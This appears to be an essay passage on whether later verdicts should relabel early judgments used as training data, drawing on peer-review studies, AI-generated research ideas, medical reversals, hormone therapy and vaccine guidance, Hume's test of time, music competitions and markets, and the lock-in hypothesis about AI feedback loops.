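The method resembles the word models that Zhang and colleagues trained on newspapers, with papers in place of words. A program follows citation links from paper to paper in many random walks, then gives similar lists of numbers to papers that turn up near each other. Each paper gets two lists, one for the work it builds on and one for the work that builds on it. Its disruption score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is low if later papers keep drawing on the same sources, because the lists then point in similar directions, and high if later papers stop drawing on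 them.

Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.003) among 8,586 accepted papers. Restricted range may have lowered that figure, but it can't explain why Huang also found almost no difference between the accepted papers and 13,716 rejected ones. The average disruption score was 0.760 for accepted papers and 0.762 for rejected papers, and 10.3 percent of rejected papers were in the top tenth, compared with 9.5 percent of accepted papers.

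Huang's study is weaker evidence than the size of its dataset suggests. It counted only citations from one ICLR submission to another, so it misses any influence on other fields or conferences. The citation database had no match for 23 percent of the papers, mostly recent or rejected ones never posted elsewhere, and only 62 percent received a disruption score. The rejected papers in the comparison are therefore the ones that stayed visible, which are probably better than the average rejected paper.

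The rankings are also unstable. When Huang generated the random walks by another procedure, the new ranking of individual papers had a slightly negative correlation with the original. Review scores can hardly correlate well with a ranking that changes so much with the method of computing it. Huang reports that averages over large groups are more stable, which makes the comparison of accepted and rejected papers more credible than the correlation with review scores. But the measure can also underrate a paper when later researchers continue to draw on the work it extended. For this reason, it places an award-winning 2021 paper on image generation in the 26th percentile.

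Among the same submissions, rejected papers that had scored close to the acceptance line later had a median of nine citations, while those that had scored well below it had a median of five. Reviewers' scores therefore gave some indication of how often a paper would be cited, although Huang found no evidence that they predicted whether it would change the direction of research.

Huang also found that, relative to disruption scores, reviewers favoured papers on fashionable topics, such as text-to-video generation, and marked down those on niche topics, such as quantum machine learning. Reviewers at the time may have shared an error, or the pattern may come from the measure, since papers in a crowded field tend to cite the same predecessors and so score low on disruption.

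A language model did no better at picking out the papers that became prominent. Huang gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each paper's title and abstract and asked it to rate the paper's potential for disruption from 0 to 10. The model rated a paper from the 2 percent most cited by other ICLR papers above another paper chosen at random 42 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

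The test was partly unfair because the instructions told the model that disruption differs from citation counts. A newer model that read the whole paper might also do better. Still, when Huang had five models from four companies rate a sample of 2,000 papers, the models' ratings correlated at 0.60 on average. Evaluators that agree this well can look reliable to a developer who has no later outcomes to check them against.

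### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Citations take years to accumulate and depend on much besides quality. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found a faster way to test early ratings. They started from an earlier study in which experts rated short proposals for research on language models, some written by expert researchers and others by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The raters preferred the system's proposals.

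Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the proposals. Each researcher named the topics they knew and received a random proposal from within them, without being told whether it came from an expert or the model. Experts had written 19 of the proposals and the model 24. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and delivered working code and a four-page paper. They could adjust details such as datasets and baselines, but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, scoring them out of 10.

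| | Expert ideas, before | Model ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored higher than the expert ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. Afterwards the expert ideas scored higher on all four, but none of those differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. However, the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further on every measure. They dropped by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, while the scores for the expert ideas barely changed except on the overall measure, where they dropped by 0.6.

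When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, the expert ideas scored significantly higher after execution on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. However, the four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about whether experts or the model produce better ideas, so counting each project once is safer. The model's ideas lost their early lead, but the evidence that the expert ideas overtook them is only suggestive.

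Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers found the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original proposals and rated their code equally good. The researchers replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the model's projects because recruiting people would have cost too much, but excluding those six did not change the result.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Those who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. Those who read the finished paper could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few proposal reviewers had raised. In most cases an idea's early score was only weakly related to its later one. For the model's ideas, early and later excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation.

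The study covers 43 projects, all on ways of prompting language models, and the ideas came from a model that is now two years old, so the results don't show how good current models are at proposing research. They do suggest that experts can, as a group, overrate one kind of proposal. A reward model trained on the early ratings would have learned to favour ideas that sound like the language model's.

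### What reviewers are asked to judge

Much of this evidence does little to show that reviewers did their job badly, because they were not asked to predict citations. Huang does not interpret the ICLR results as a failure of peer review, and suggests that conferences select for rigor, immediate contribution and fit. In 2014, NeurIPS told reviewers that a technically strong paper might generate little further research, and that a flawed one might open a new direction. A reviewer who gave the first a high score and the second a low one was following the instructions, and later citations do not contradict either score.

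Researchers also cite papers for reasons unrelated to rigor. Church and colleagues observe that the most cited papers often help others make progress, as datasets, software tools and surveys do, while a paper that settles a topic gets no citations because nobody writes on it afterwards. A rejected paper that becomes famous may also have deserved rejection in the form the reviewers saw. *ReviewGuard* (2026) presents a model whose ratings track later citations better than human scores do, but cautions that a rejected paper's later success does not establish that the rejection was mistaken.

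That defence covers only part of what reviewers were asked to do. Under the same NeurIPS instructions, they also had to judge significance, one of four criteria, including whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them. Citations are a reasonable check on that forecast. When reviewers gave a separate mark for impact, it predicted citations better than the main score did, but the correlation was only 0.16. Reviewers may be much better at judging rigor, but these studies can't confirm it because none checked whether results in accepted papers held up more often than those in rejected ones.

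A single review score mixes judgments of a paper's soundness with predictions of its influence, and the two can't be separated if the training set stores only the score. If a reviewer called a proof incomplete and the paper later collected a thousand citations, the label for the proof should stay the same. If the reviewer wrote that nobody would build on the work, the citations are a good reason to change that label.

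## How medical practice and guidelines get reversed

Randomized controlled trials test early judgments in medicine more directly than citations do. Researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or an alternative, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. When doctors already use the treatment, the trial tests a judgment the profession has made.

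A *medical reversal* occurs when a stronger study finds that an established practice is no better than a lesser or earlier alternative, such as a placebo, an older drug or no treatment. Medicine more often changes because a new practice proves better than the standard one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) sorted 1,344 articles about medical practices that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. In 756 articles, a new practice beat the standard one, while 146 reversed an established practice and 138 reaffirmed one. The rest were inconclusive or found that a new practice did not improve on the current one.

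Replacement and reversal affect old labels differently. A preference pair that ranks a drug above a placebo may remain correct after a better drug replaces the old one, but a reversal would show that the pair is wrong.

### Nearly 400 reversals in three journals

The largest count comes from *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). They searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* only from 2011 to 2017 because Prasad and colleagues had already covered its earlier years. Of 7,036 articles, 3,017 reported randomized trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, which doctors used only within trials. The other 1,644 tested established practices, and 415 of those trials had negative results.

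The researchers then looked for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on a question, for each of the 415 practices. They dropped 19 because a review contradicted the trial, which left 396 reversals. Two people screened each article independently, and four physicians checked the final list. A practice could stay on the list without a review that agreed with the trial. Reviews supported 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive about 109, and the researchers found no review for the other 78.

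Some of the 396 reversals are convincing. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10 percent of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5 percent of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5 percent of patients with stockings and 1 percent of those without.

Some reversals rest only on a trial that did not prove a benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of reversals includes annual mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial with about 161,000 participants. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower in the screened group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 34 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. They counted this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a substantial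 benefit. The review they cite in support argues instead that screening harms more women through unnecessary diagnoses than it helps.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues also defined "established" broadly, as they acknowledged when peer reviewers asked whether the definition was too permissive. A practice qualified if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, so actual use ranged from occasional to nearly universal. The list is also closer to a count of trials than of practices. For example, bypass surgery on a beating heart appears twice because two trials tested it.

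Even so, few datasets of quality judgments have had this much checking. The project took 7,000 hours of work, or about 18 for each reversal found.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied similar methods to three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. It found 1,542 randomized trials, 1,047 of new practices and 495 of established ones, and identified 64 reversals.

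The 64 trials that ended in reversal were 4.2 percent of all 1,542 trials and 12.9 percent of the 495 that tested established practice. Neither figure measures the share of all cancer care that doesn't work.

The 4 percent figure is poor evidence that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, though Haslam and colleagues interpret it that way. Two-thirds of the trials in the denominator tested new practices, so they could not have produced a reversal however bad standard care was.

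Newer counts use the narrower denominator. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covers six journals on digestive and liver disease. In *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024) started from US recommendations for COVID-19 and looked for trials that had tested them.

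| Count | What it covers | Established or recommended practices tested | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years* | Six gastroenterology journals, 2015–2019 | 212 | 52 | 25% |
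| Kacew and colleagues | US COVID-19 recommendations | 72 | 25 | 35% |

Forty percent of the articles that tested an established practice in one journal over ten years found it no better than a lesser alternative. People often misread percentages like this as the share of medicine that is wrong. When the 40 percent figure came out, Advisory Board (2013), a health care research company, reported that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective. Kacew and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original count, made the same mistake in 2024 when they wrote that 40 percent of widely adopted practices had been reversed.

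Researchers tend to test medical practices they doubt, not ones that clearly work, such as setting broken legs. This raises the share of tested practices that are reversed above the true share of bad practice. Other factors lower the share reversed. Companies have little reason to pay for trials that might discredit products they already sell, and industry was the sole funder of only 9 percent of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found. Many negative trials also go unpublished.

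Two of the counts show opposite patterns, which suggests that this selection is strong. In the cancer journals, 46 percent of the trials of new practices had negative results, against 14 percent of the trials of established ones. In the *New England Journal*, new practices failed to improve on current care in 17 percent of articles, while established practices failed in 40 percent. The difference probably comes from which trials researchers choose to run and which results the journals print, because established care is unlikely to be much more reliable than new ideas in cancer and much less reliable elsewhere.

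The COVID-19 study shows how much untested practices matter because it started with a full list of the 224 new practices that US authorities recommended. Researchers tested 72 of them in randomized trials and reversed 25. The other 152 were never tested that way. The share of the 224 that were mistaken could therefore be anywhere from 11 percent, if all the untested practices worked, to 79 percent, if none did. The 35 percent in the table is the right estimate for the whole list only if the untested practices would have failed as often as the tested ones.

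None of these figures gives the probability that a practice will be reversed within a stated period. Haslam and colleagues found that the reversed cancer practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years, with a range from 1 to 50, before a trial discredited them. Because the median covers only practices that failed, it doesn't show that a practice is safe after nine years. A forecast would also need the ages of practices that survived and of those that nobody tested.

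### Why guidelines change less often

A failed trial does not automatically change official advice. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive editions of guidelines that 20 medical societies published from 1990 to 2019. Across the 129 topics with more than one edition, it found only 11 reversed recommendations, in 10 guidelines.

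Much of the gap between this figure and the 25 percent of trials in the same field comes from the method of counting. Guidelines contain many recommendations that nobody has tested in a trial. Gholami and colleagues also counted a reversal only if the society rejected its earlier advice without recommending another treatment instead, so they did not count recommendations that a society quietly dropped.

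The reasons for the 11 changes vary in quality. Seven of the new recommendations cited randomized trials. In 2010, for example, an American society suggested considering the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, citing one trial that had found fewer deaths. By 2018, nine more trials had found no improvement in short-term survival, and the society withdrew its support. In another case, a society changed its advice on monitoring patients with liver failure without citing a study for either the old advice or the new.

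Medical societies also copy one another's guidelines. In 2003 an American endoscopy society recommended antibiotics to prevent heart infections in some patients, relying on a guideline from the American Heart Association. Five years later it dropped the advice because the association had changed its own. The endoscopy society followed the association both times, so a training set that included both societies' guidelines would seem to contain two independent judgments and two independent reversals when it contained only one of each.

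### Hormone therapy from 1996 to 2026

Hormone therapy for menopause shows how one treatment can seem to be reversed twice. Doctors prescribe estrogen, often with a second hormone called a progestogen, to relieve hot flashes and other symptoms. By the 1990s many also believed that it protected the heart. *Current Concepts in Postmenopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy* (Mayeaux and Johnson, 1996) listed heart protection among the benefits with strong scientific support. Official advice was more reserved. In *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996), the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, advised doctors to discuss the possible benefits and risks with all women around menopause, but did not advise women to take the drugs.

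The main test was the Women's Health Initiative, whose first results appeared in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002). Researchers assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a combined hormone pill or a placebo and planned to follow them for 8.5 years. After an average of 5.2 years, the safety board recommended stopping the trial because breast cancer had passed the trial's limit and overall harms outweighed benefits.

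Coronary heart disease was 29 percent more common in the hormone group, although the researchers had hoped it would be less common. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Death rates did not differ. The researchers concluded that women should not start or continue this combination to prevent heart disease.

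The task force came to a similar view in *Postmenopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy for the Primary Prevention of Chronic Conditions*, stating that the harms of combined therapy probably exceed its preventive benefits in most women. It did not evaluate the treatment of symptoms. US regulators went further and, from 2003, required label changes for the whole class of drugs. The labels came to include a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia, including on products that women used only for symptoms.

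*Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Rossouw et al., 2007) later combined the 2002 trial with a companion trial of estrogen alone and divided the women by time since menopause. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means heart disease was less frequent with hormones than with a placebo.

| Years since menopause | Hazard ratio for heart disease (95% confidence interval) | Events per 10,000 women per year |
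|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 (0.50–1.16) | 6 fewer |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84–1.45) | 4 more |
| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03–1.58) | 17 more |

The pattern suggests that hormones may be less dangerous to the heart, or even helpful, when women start them early. But the confidence interval for the women who started earliest includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm, and the trend missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Grouping the women by age instead gave a weaker trend. Hormones raised the risk of stroke by about a third regardless of when women started. A summary in NEJM Clinician says the trend came mainly from the women who took estrogen alone, so it is weak evidence about the combined pill.

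On 10 November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapy. The agency explained that the women in the original trials were 63 years old on average, while women usually seek treatment for hot flashes between 45 and 55. It also argued that the warnings had discouraged women who would benefit. Pharmacy Times (2026) reported on 12 February that the FDA had approved the first six revised labels.

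The agency kept information about heart disease and breast cancer on the labels of pills, patches and other products that act on the whole body, but outside the boxed warning. It also kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on those products that contain estrogen alone. It removed only the dementia warning completely, because the studies behind it had enrolled women aged 65 and over.

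The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, made stronger claims than these in its press release. It said that women who start early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50 percent. In the 2007 analysis, the interval for heart disease ran from a 50 percent reduction to a 16 percent increase, and strokes went up. A model trained on the press release would learn a more confident verdict than one trained on the label.

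These events involved separate judgments about different uses of hormone therapy, so a dataset that stores a single label for it would make them look like a change from good to bad and back. The 2002 trial overturned the belief that hormone therapy prevents heart disease in postmenopausal women generally, and the FDA did not restore that belief. The approved uses it lists are relieving symptoms and, for some products, preventing osteoporosis. The trial provided little direct evidence about treating hot flashes in women of about 50. The boxed warnings extended its results to these women anyway, and in 2025 the FDA partly undid that. Whether early treatment protects the heart remains unsettled. A usable label would have to record the purpose of the treatment, the patient's age, the type of hormone and the date.

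### Two vaccine schedules at the same time

One agency controls the label in the hormone case, but American parents and doctors have recently had two national authorities to choose from for advice on childhood vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, publishes the official schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the largest professional society of American children's doctors, worked with the CDC on a common schedule for decades, until the two separated in 2025.

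In May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics published a schedule that recommended them for all children aged 6 to 23 months. In December the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and left the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The academy continued to recommend the vaccine for all newborns. In January 2026 the CDC recommended vaccinating every child against 11 diseases, down from 17. Later that month the academy issued its own schedule, which kept the broader recommendations.

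A rule that always takes the latest guideline would have adopted the CDC's position at the beginning of January and the academy's by the end of the month, although the evidence about hepatitis B had not changed in those weeks. A preference for official sources would determine which body to follow, but not whether that body's new judgment is better than its old one.

The CDC's January decision was also not a medical reversal in the sense that Herrera-Perez and colleagues use. The government justified it mainly by comparing the American schedule with those of other wealthy countries and citing a loss of public trust. It did not rely on new trials in which the vaccines had failed. Countries can reasonably choose different schedules from the same evidence because disease rates and access to care differ, but such a change gives no reason to relabel earlier statements that the vaccines prevent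 disease.

The two bodies disagree, so there is no single later verdict on the schedule. A dataset can record what each body recommended and when. If its builders must choose between the recommendations, they have to compare the evidence behind them, because the dates don't show which one is right.

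## When the later consensus is the better judge

The two vaccine schedules illustrate that a judgment isn't better just because it is newer. People who trust later judgments usually do so because they believe that local biases fade, that later judges have more evidence, and that many judges in different places come to agree. Each belief can hold for some reversals but not others.

### Hume's argument and Savile's

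The best-known argument for trusting posterity comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume starts from the puzzle that people treat some preferences as absurd, even though it seems that no liking can be mistaken, because a liking makes no claim about anything outside the person who has it. He thought that anyone who ranked the translator John Ogilby equal to Milton, or John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison, was as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

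Hume's solution is that some people judge better than others. A good critic notices fine detail, has practised judging the art, has compared many works, is free of prejudice and has good sense. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics. Hume admits that people will argue about who qualifies, but he also offers lasting admiration as a sign of merit that doesn't depend on picking the right critics. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a time, but later readers and foreigners see the faults.

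The philosopher Anthony Savile turned this sign into a definition in *The Test of Time* (1982). A work passes the test if it holds people's attention for long enough, for its own sake, for reasons that bear on its merit as art, and under an appropriate interpretation. Savile argues that depth and beauty best explain why great works keep people's attention while others lose it. As a review in the London Review of Books points out, he does not define survival as merit. The strength of his case therefore depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

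In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson argues that the test should track whether a particular judgment lasts, rather than whether a work keeps getting attention. Publishers still issue William McGonagall's poems more than a century after his death because readers enjoy how bad they are. Under Robson's test, the judgment that Dante is a great poet passes, and so does the judgment that McGonagall is a terrible one. This test suits training data better because a label also records a judgment. Counts of editions or citations measure attention, so they would give McGonagall credit.

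### Which biases time removes

Personal interest fades most reliably with time. As Robson says of Sophocles, nobody alive is his friend or enemy, and nobody gains from his success. The novelty of his plays also wore off long ago.

Robson extends the argument to smaller distortions that psychologists have measured. In one experiment, people who had to explain why they liked two paintings tended to favor the representational one, while people who had to explain what they disliked tended to favor the other. He expects such influences to average out over many critics in many eras. But a large enough panel assembled this year, under varied conditions, would also average out most of them, so they are no reason to wait for a later consensus. Robson also cites the tendency of right-handed people to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right, but most people in every century are right-handed,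 so waiting can't remove that bias.

Waiting helps with errors that later periods don't share, but critics undervalued work by women and by poor or non-white artists for centuries. Robson accepts that this kept good work out of the canon. He concludes that lasting praise is evidence of merit but that its absence isn't evidence of anything, since works also disappear because people lose, damage or never notice them. He adds that privilege was never enough to make a work last. Most art by privileged people who flattered the establishment has been forgotten, so the art that survived probably had more than privilege in its favor.

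This is a fair defence of the praise that canonical works receive. It doesn't support ranking them above works that critics ignored, which is what a preference pair would do.

### What later judges know

In a story Hume borrows from *Don Quixote*, new evidence settles a dispute about taste. Two men with a reputation for judging wine drink from the same cask. One says the wine is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

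A clinical trial can settle a dispute about a treatment, as the key found in the barrel settled the dispute about the wine in Hume's story. Art critics rarely get such decisive evidence, though a new attribution sometimes comes close. Their judgment improves mostly through comparison and rereading. Hume thinks a first reading is too hurried to show how the parts of a work fit together, and that a showy kind of beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A critic who has seen what other artists did in the next fifty years can also tell which features of a work were unusual.

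Later judges lose evidence too. They may not know the language well, or the events the work alludes to. Hume asks critics to put themselves in the position of the original audience, and Savile requires that a work survive under the best reading available when it was new. The reviewer in the London Review of Books finds this too strict. The Bible would fail because people have reinterpreted it so often, and few readers approach even the most famous works in the required way. A work can therefore keep its high reputation while successive generations admire different things in it, and that kind of agreement is weaker evidence about the first rating than it seems.

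Hume also claims that taste is steadier than science. Aristotle, Epicurus and Descartes each gave way to a successor, he writes, while Virgil and Terence kept their hold on readers. He takes this turnover as a sign that philosophical and scientific verdicts depend on fashion. For ratings, though, frequent reversal can be a good sign. Doctors abandon treatments partly because trials can prove them wrong, while a mistaken judgment about a poem may last because nobody can prove it wrong. Hume partly concedes this when he says that the two tasters would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the cask and found the key, but would have found it harder to convince anyone.

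When a judgment is reversed only because readers differ in age or custom, the later verdict has no more authority than the earlier one. Hume suggests that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he calls such differences blameless. He says the same of differences in custom between two periods. Although he considers Terence's standing with readers undisputed, he says that French and English audiences do not enjoy Terence's *Andria* because the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage. He makes an exception for morals, and counts it as a real defect, even in Homer, when a poem presents cruelty without disapproval.

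### How independent the agreement is

London schools taught Homer partly because earlier Europeans had admired him, so his admirers in Athens, Rome, Paris and London did not judge him entirely independently.

In *Contingencies of Value*, the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1988) argues that texts endure through a continuous interaction among changing conditions, a work that people keep reinterpreting, and the ways a culture selects things and passes them on. She compares the process to the evolution of species. She doesn't assume that each generation rediscovers a text's merits, and she rejects the idea that powerful institutions simply conspire to preserve it. For example, teachers assign a play that they read at school, publishers keep it in print because teachers assign it, and critics write about it because their readers know it. The play remains important even if none of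 them asks whether another play is better.

A stronger version of the argument is that canonical works survive because they support the established order. *Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock*, a set of University of Alberta notes on the debate, attributes to Smith the claim that works radically undercutting establishment ideologies would not survive, and raises Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound* as a possible counterexample. Charles Altieri had already argued in *An Idea and Ideal of a Literary Canon* (1983) that it is a mistake to read cultural history only in terms of interests and ideologies, because various canonical works can transcend any single structure of social interest.

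Altieri's point is a stronger objection to the harder version than to the comparison with evolution, which doesn't need one interest to dominate throughout. The comparison is even compatible with something like Hume's view. Just as a species that has survived several climates is probably hardy, a poem that has pleased readers under very different conditions probably has qualities that suit many kinds of reader. This inference only works if the conditions differ, though. According to the Alberta notes, Smith holds that Homer has no value for people without a Western education, and Robson agrees that a reputation would be more secure if it held across cultures and not only across time.

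Repeated exposure could produce agreement that depends even less on merit. Robson describes an experiment in which the psychologist James Cutting repeatedly showed students particular Impressionist paintings, often without their noticing. The students came to like those paintings more. If museums and publishers keep showing the public the same works, a canon could sustain itself. Robson replies that a later study found the opposite effect for bad art, with people liking Thomas Kinkade's paintings less the more they saw them. He also points out that exposure affects everyone who looks at pictures, including the first critics, so it is no reason to prefer those critics' opinion.

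Whether later critics copy earlier ones is a separate matter. Robson grants that if they copied slavishly, their agreement would add nothing. He thinks they keep enough independence, because critics so often overturn what their predecessors said. That rules out complete copying, but partial copying is expensive too. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the average of n equally accurate judges is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

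n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, a hundred critics are worth about 4.8 independent critics, and a million are worth no more than five.

When later judges tend to copy earlier ones, a reversal is more informative than a confirmation. A judge who agrees with the first verdict may simply have copied it, while one who disagrees has resisted its influence. However, everyone after the first prominent dissenter may have copied that dissenter.

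### A piano competition partly decided by lot

It is hard to measure how much a first verdict shapes later ones, because good work tends both to win prizes and to last. Ginsburgh and van Ours got around this problem in *Expert opinion and compensation* by studying Belgium's Queen Elisabeth piano competition. The organizers draw the playing order at random before the competition starts and keep it through every round. In the final, twelve pianists play, two an evening for six evenings. Each has one week to learn a concerto written for the occasion, which is also new to the jury.

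Ginsburgh covers 132 finalists in eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first evening, or who opened any of the evenings, were less likely to finish near the top. Perhaps the jury was still getting used to the new concerto, or held back high marks early on. The playing order was drawn without regard to talent, so the pianists with bad slots should have been as good as the rest on average. If they also had weaker careers, the likely cause is their lower rank.

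The researchers measured career success by counting how many of three record catalogues listed each pianist and by asking twelve music critics to rate each one from 0 (unknown) to 4 (outstanding). *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), a report on the same competitions, concludes that high scores affect later success. Since success included the critics' ratings, the draw apparently influenced later opinions of the pianists as well as their record contracts.

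The researchers used both the playing order and the pianist's gender to predict rank. Unlike the use of playing order, the use of gender is open to doubt. It is valid only if gender affected careers solely through the jury's ranking, and record companies and critics may have had prejudices of their own.

A jury's choice matters more to posterity when listeners would have chosen different winners. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law studied 370 music competitions held between 1979 and 2021 and found that juries and audiences agreed almost 40 percent of the time, and only 27 percent in piano competitions. Many finals therefore had another plausible winner, whose career might have gone better with the prize.

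### The same songs in eight separate markets

The piano study shows that an early verdict can have lasting effects, but each competition took place only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) ran the same music market several times in parallel. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

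Seeing other people's choices widened the gap between hits and failures and made the hits harder to predict. Both effects grew stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. The researchers measured a song's appeal by the choices of visitors who had seen no download counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. One song ranked 26th in appeal came first in one world and 40th in another.

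In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts deceived visitors by inverting the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real because people downloaded what they thought others had liked. But the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Free downloads by casual visitors are a poor model of how critics come to judge a novel over fifty years. Critics have time to reconsider, and some build their reputations by disagreeing. But the experiments measure how differently the same works could have fared, which historians can only guess at. They suggest that a later consensus is trustworthy about large differences in quality but partly accidental about small ones. If the works in a preference pair are close in quality, their later order may be no better as a label than their original order.

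### AI that shapes the verdicts it learns from

A jury influences critics once, but a chatbot can influence millions of people every day, and its developers may then train the next version on what those people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives shrink or vanish.

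In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and consults the same AI, which learns only from what the people report. People treat the AI's answer as independent information, although it includes their earlier opinions. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report the result to the AI with more confidence, and then receive it back.

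Let a be the weight that the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and b the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 0.1 means counting the other side's confidence at a tenth of its face value. With n people, one unit of the AI's confidence passes to each of them as b units and returns to the AI as

n × a × b units.

If this product is below 1, recycled confidence fades and fresh measurements determine what the group believes. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from fresh measurements grows only in proportion to time, so the group permanently keeps whatever belief it happened to form from the first few measurements. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the product at 0.9, and the group approached the true value. With the product at 1.1, the group settled on a false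 value every time.

They call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, but whether it is depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it treats all its users together as one source, a is 1/n and the product is b, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. In their theorem, even a slightly inaccurate belief counts as "false". The model gives good reason to think that recycled opinions create unjustified confidence, but less reason to think that the resulting belief will be badly wrong.

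The team also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, took opposing positions on a question from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who secretly based its views on theirs. On all four questions tested, the opinions converged over 200 rounds and ended near one extreme. Language models playing people may defer far more than people do, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in real life.

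Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats that about 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion, and found that it fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

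Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence also falls some way short of showing lock-in, because people who raise a narrower range of topics with a chatbot have not necessarily come to agree about them, and a new version may be useful for different tasks.

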